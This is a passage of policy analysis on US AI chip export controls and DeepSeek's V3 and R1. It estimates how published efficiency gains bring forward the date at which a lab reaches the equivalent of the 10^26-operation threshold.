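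The two sides agree on most of the facts. They disagree mainly about what the controls are for, a point Hampton made shortly before R1's release. If the aim is to keep China behind the United States, the ratio of the two countries' effective compute matters, and published software barely changes it. But if the aim is to keep China from ever reaching some dangerous capability, the date when it could get there matters, and software brings that date closer every year.

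Hampton used the 10^26-operation reporting threshold in the October 2023 US executive order on AI as a stand-in for such a capability. V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and its methods were roughly 8 to 17 times as efficient as GPT-4's, so GPT-4's methods would have needed between 2.6 × 10^25 and 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP to match it. If efficiency triples each year, then 6 to 15 months after V3, a lab repeating a run of the same size would reach the equivalent of 10^26 FLOP with no additional chips. In the central estimate, publication brings that date forward by four and a half months.
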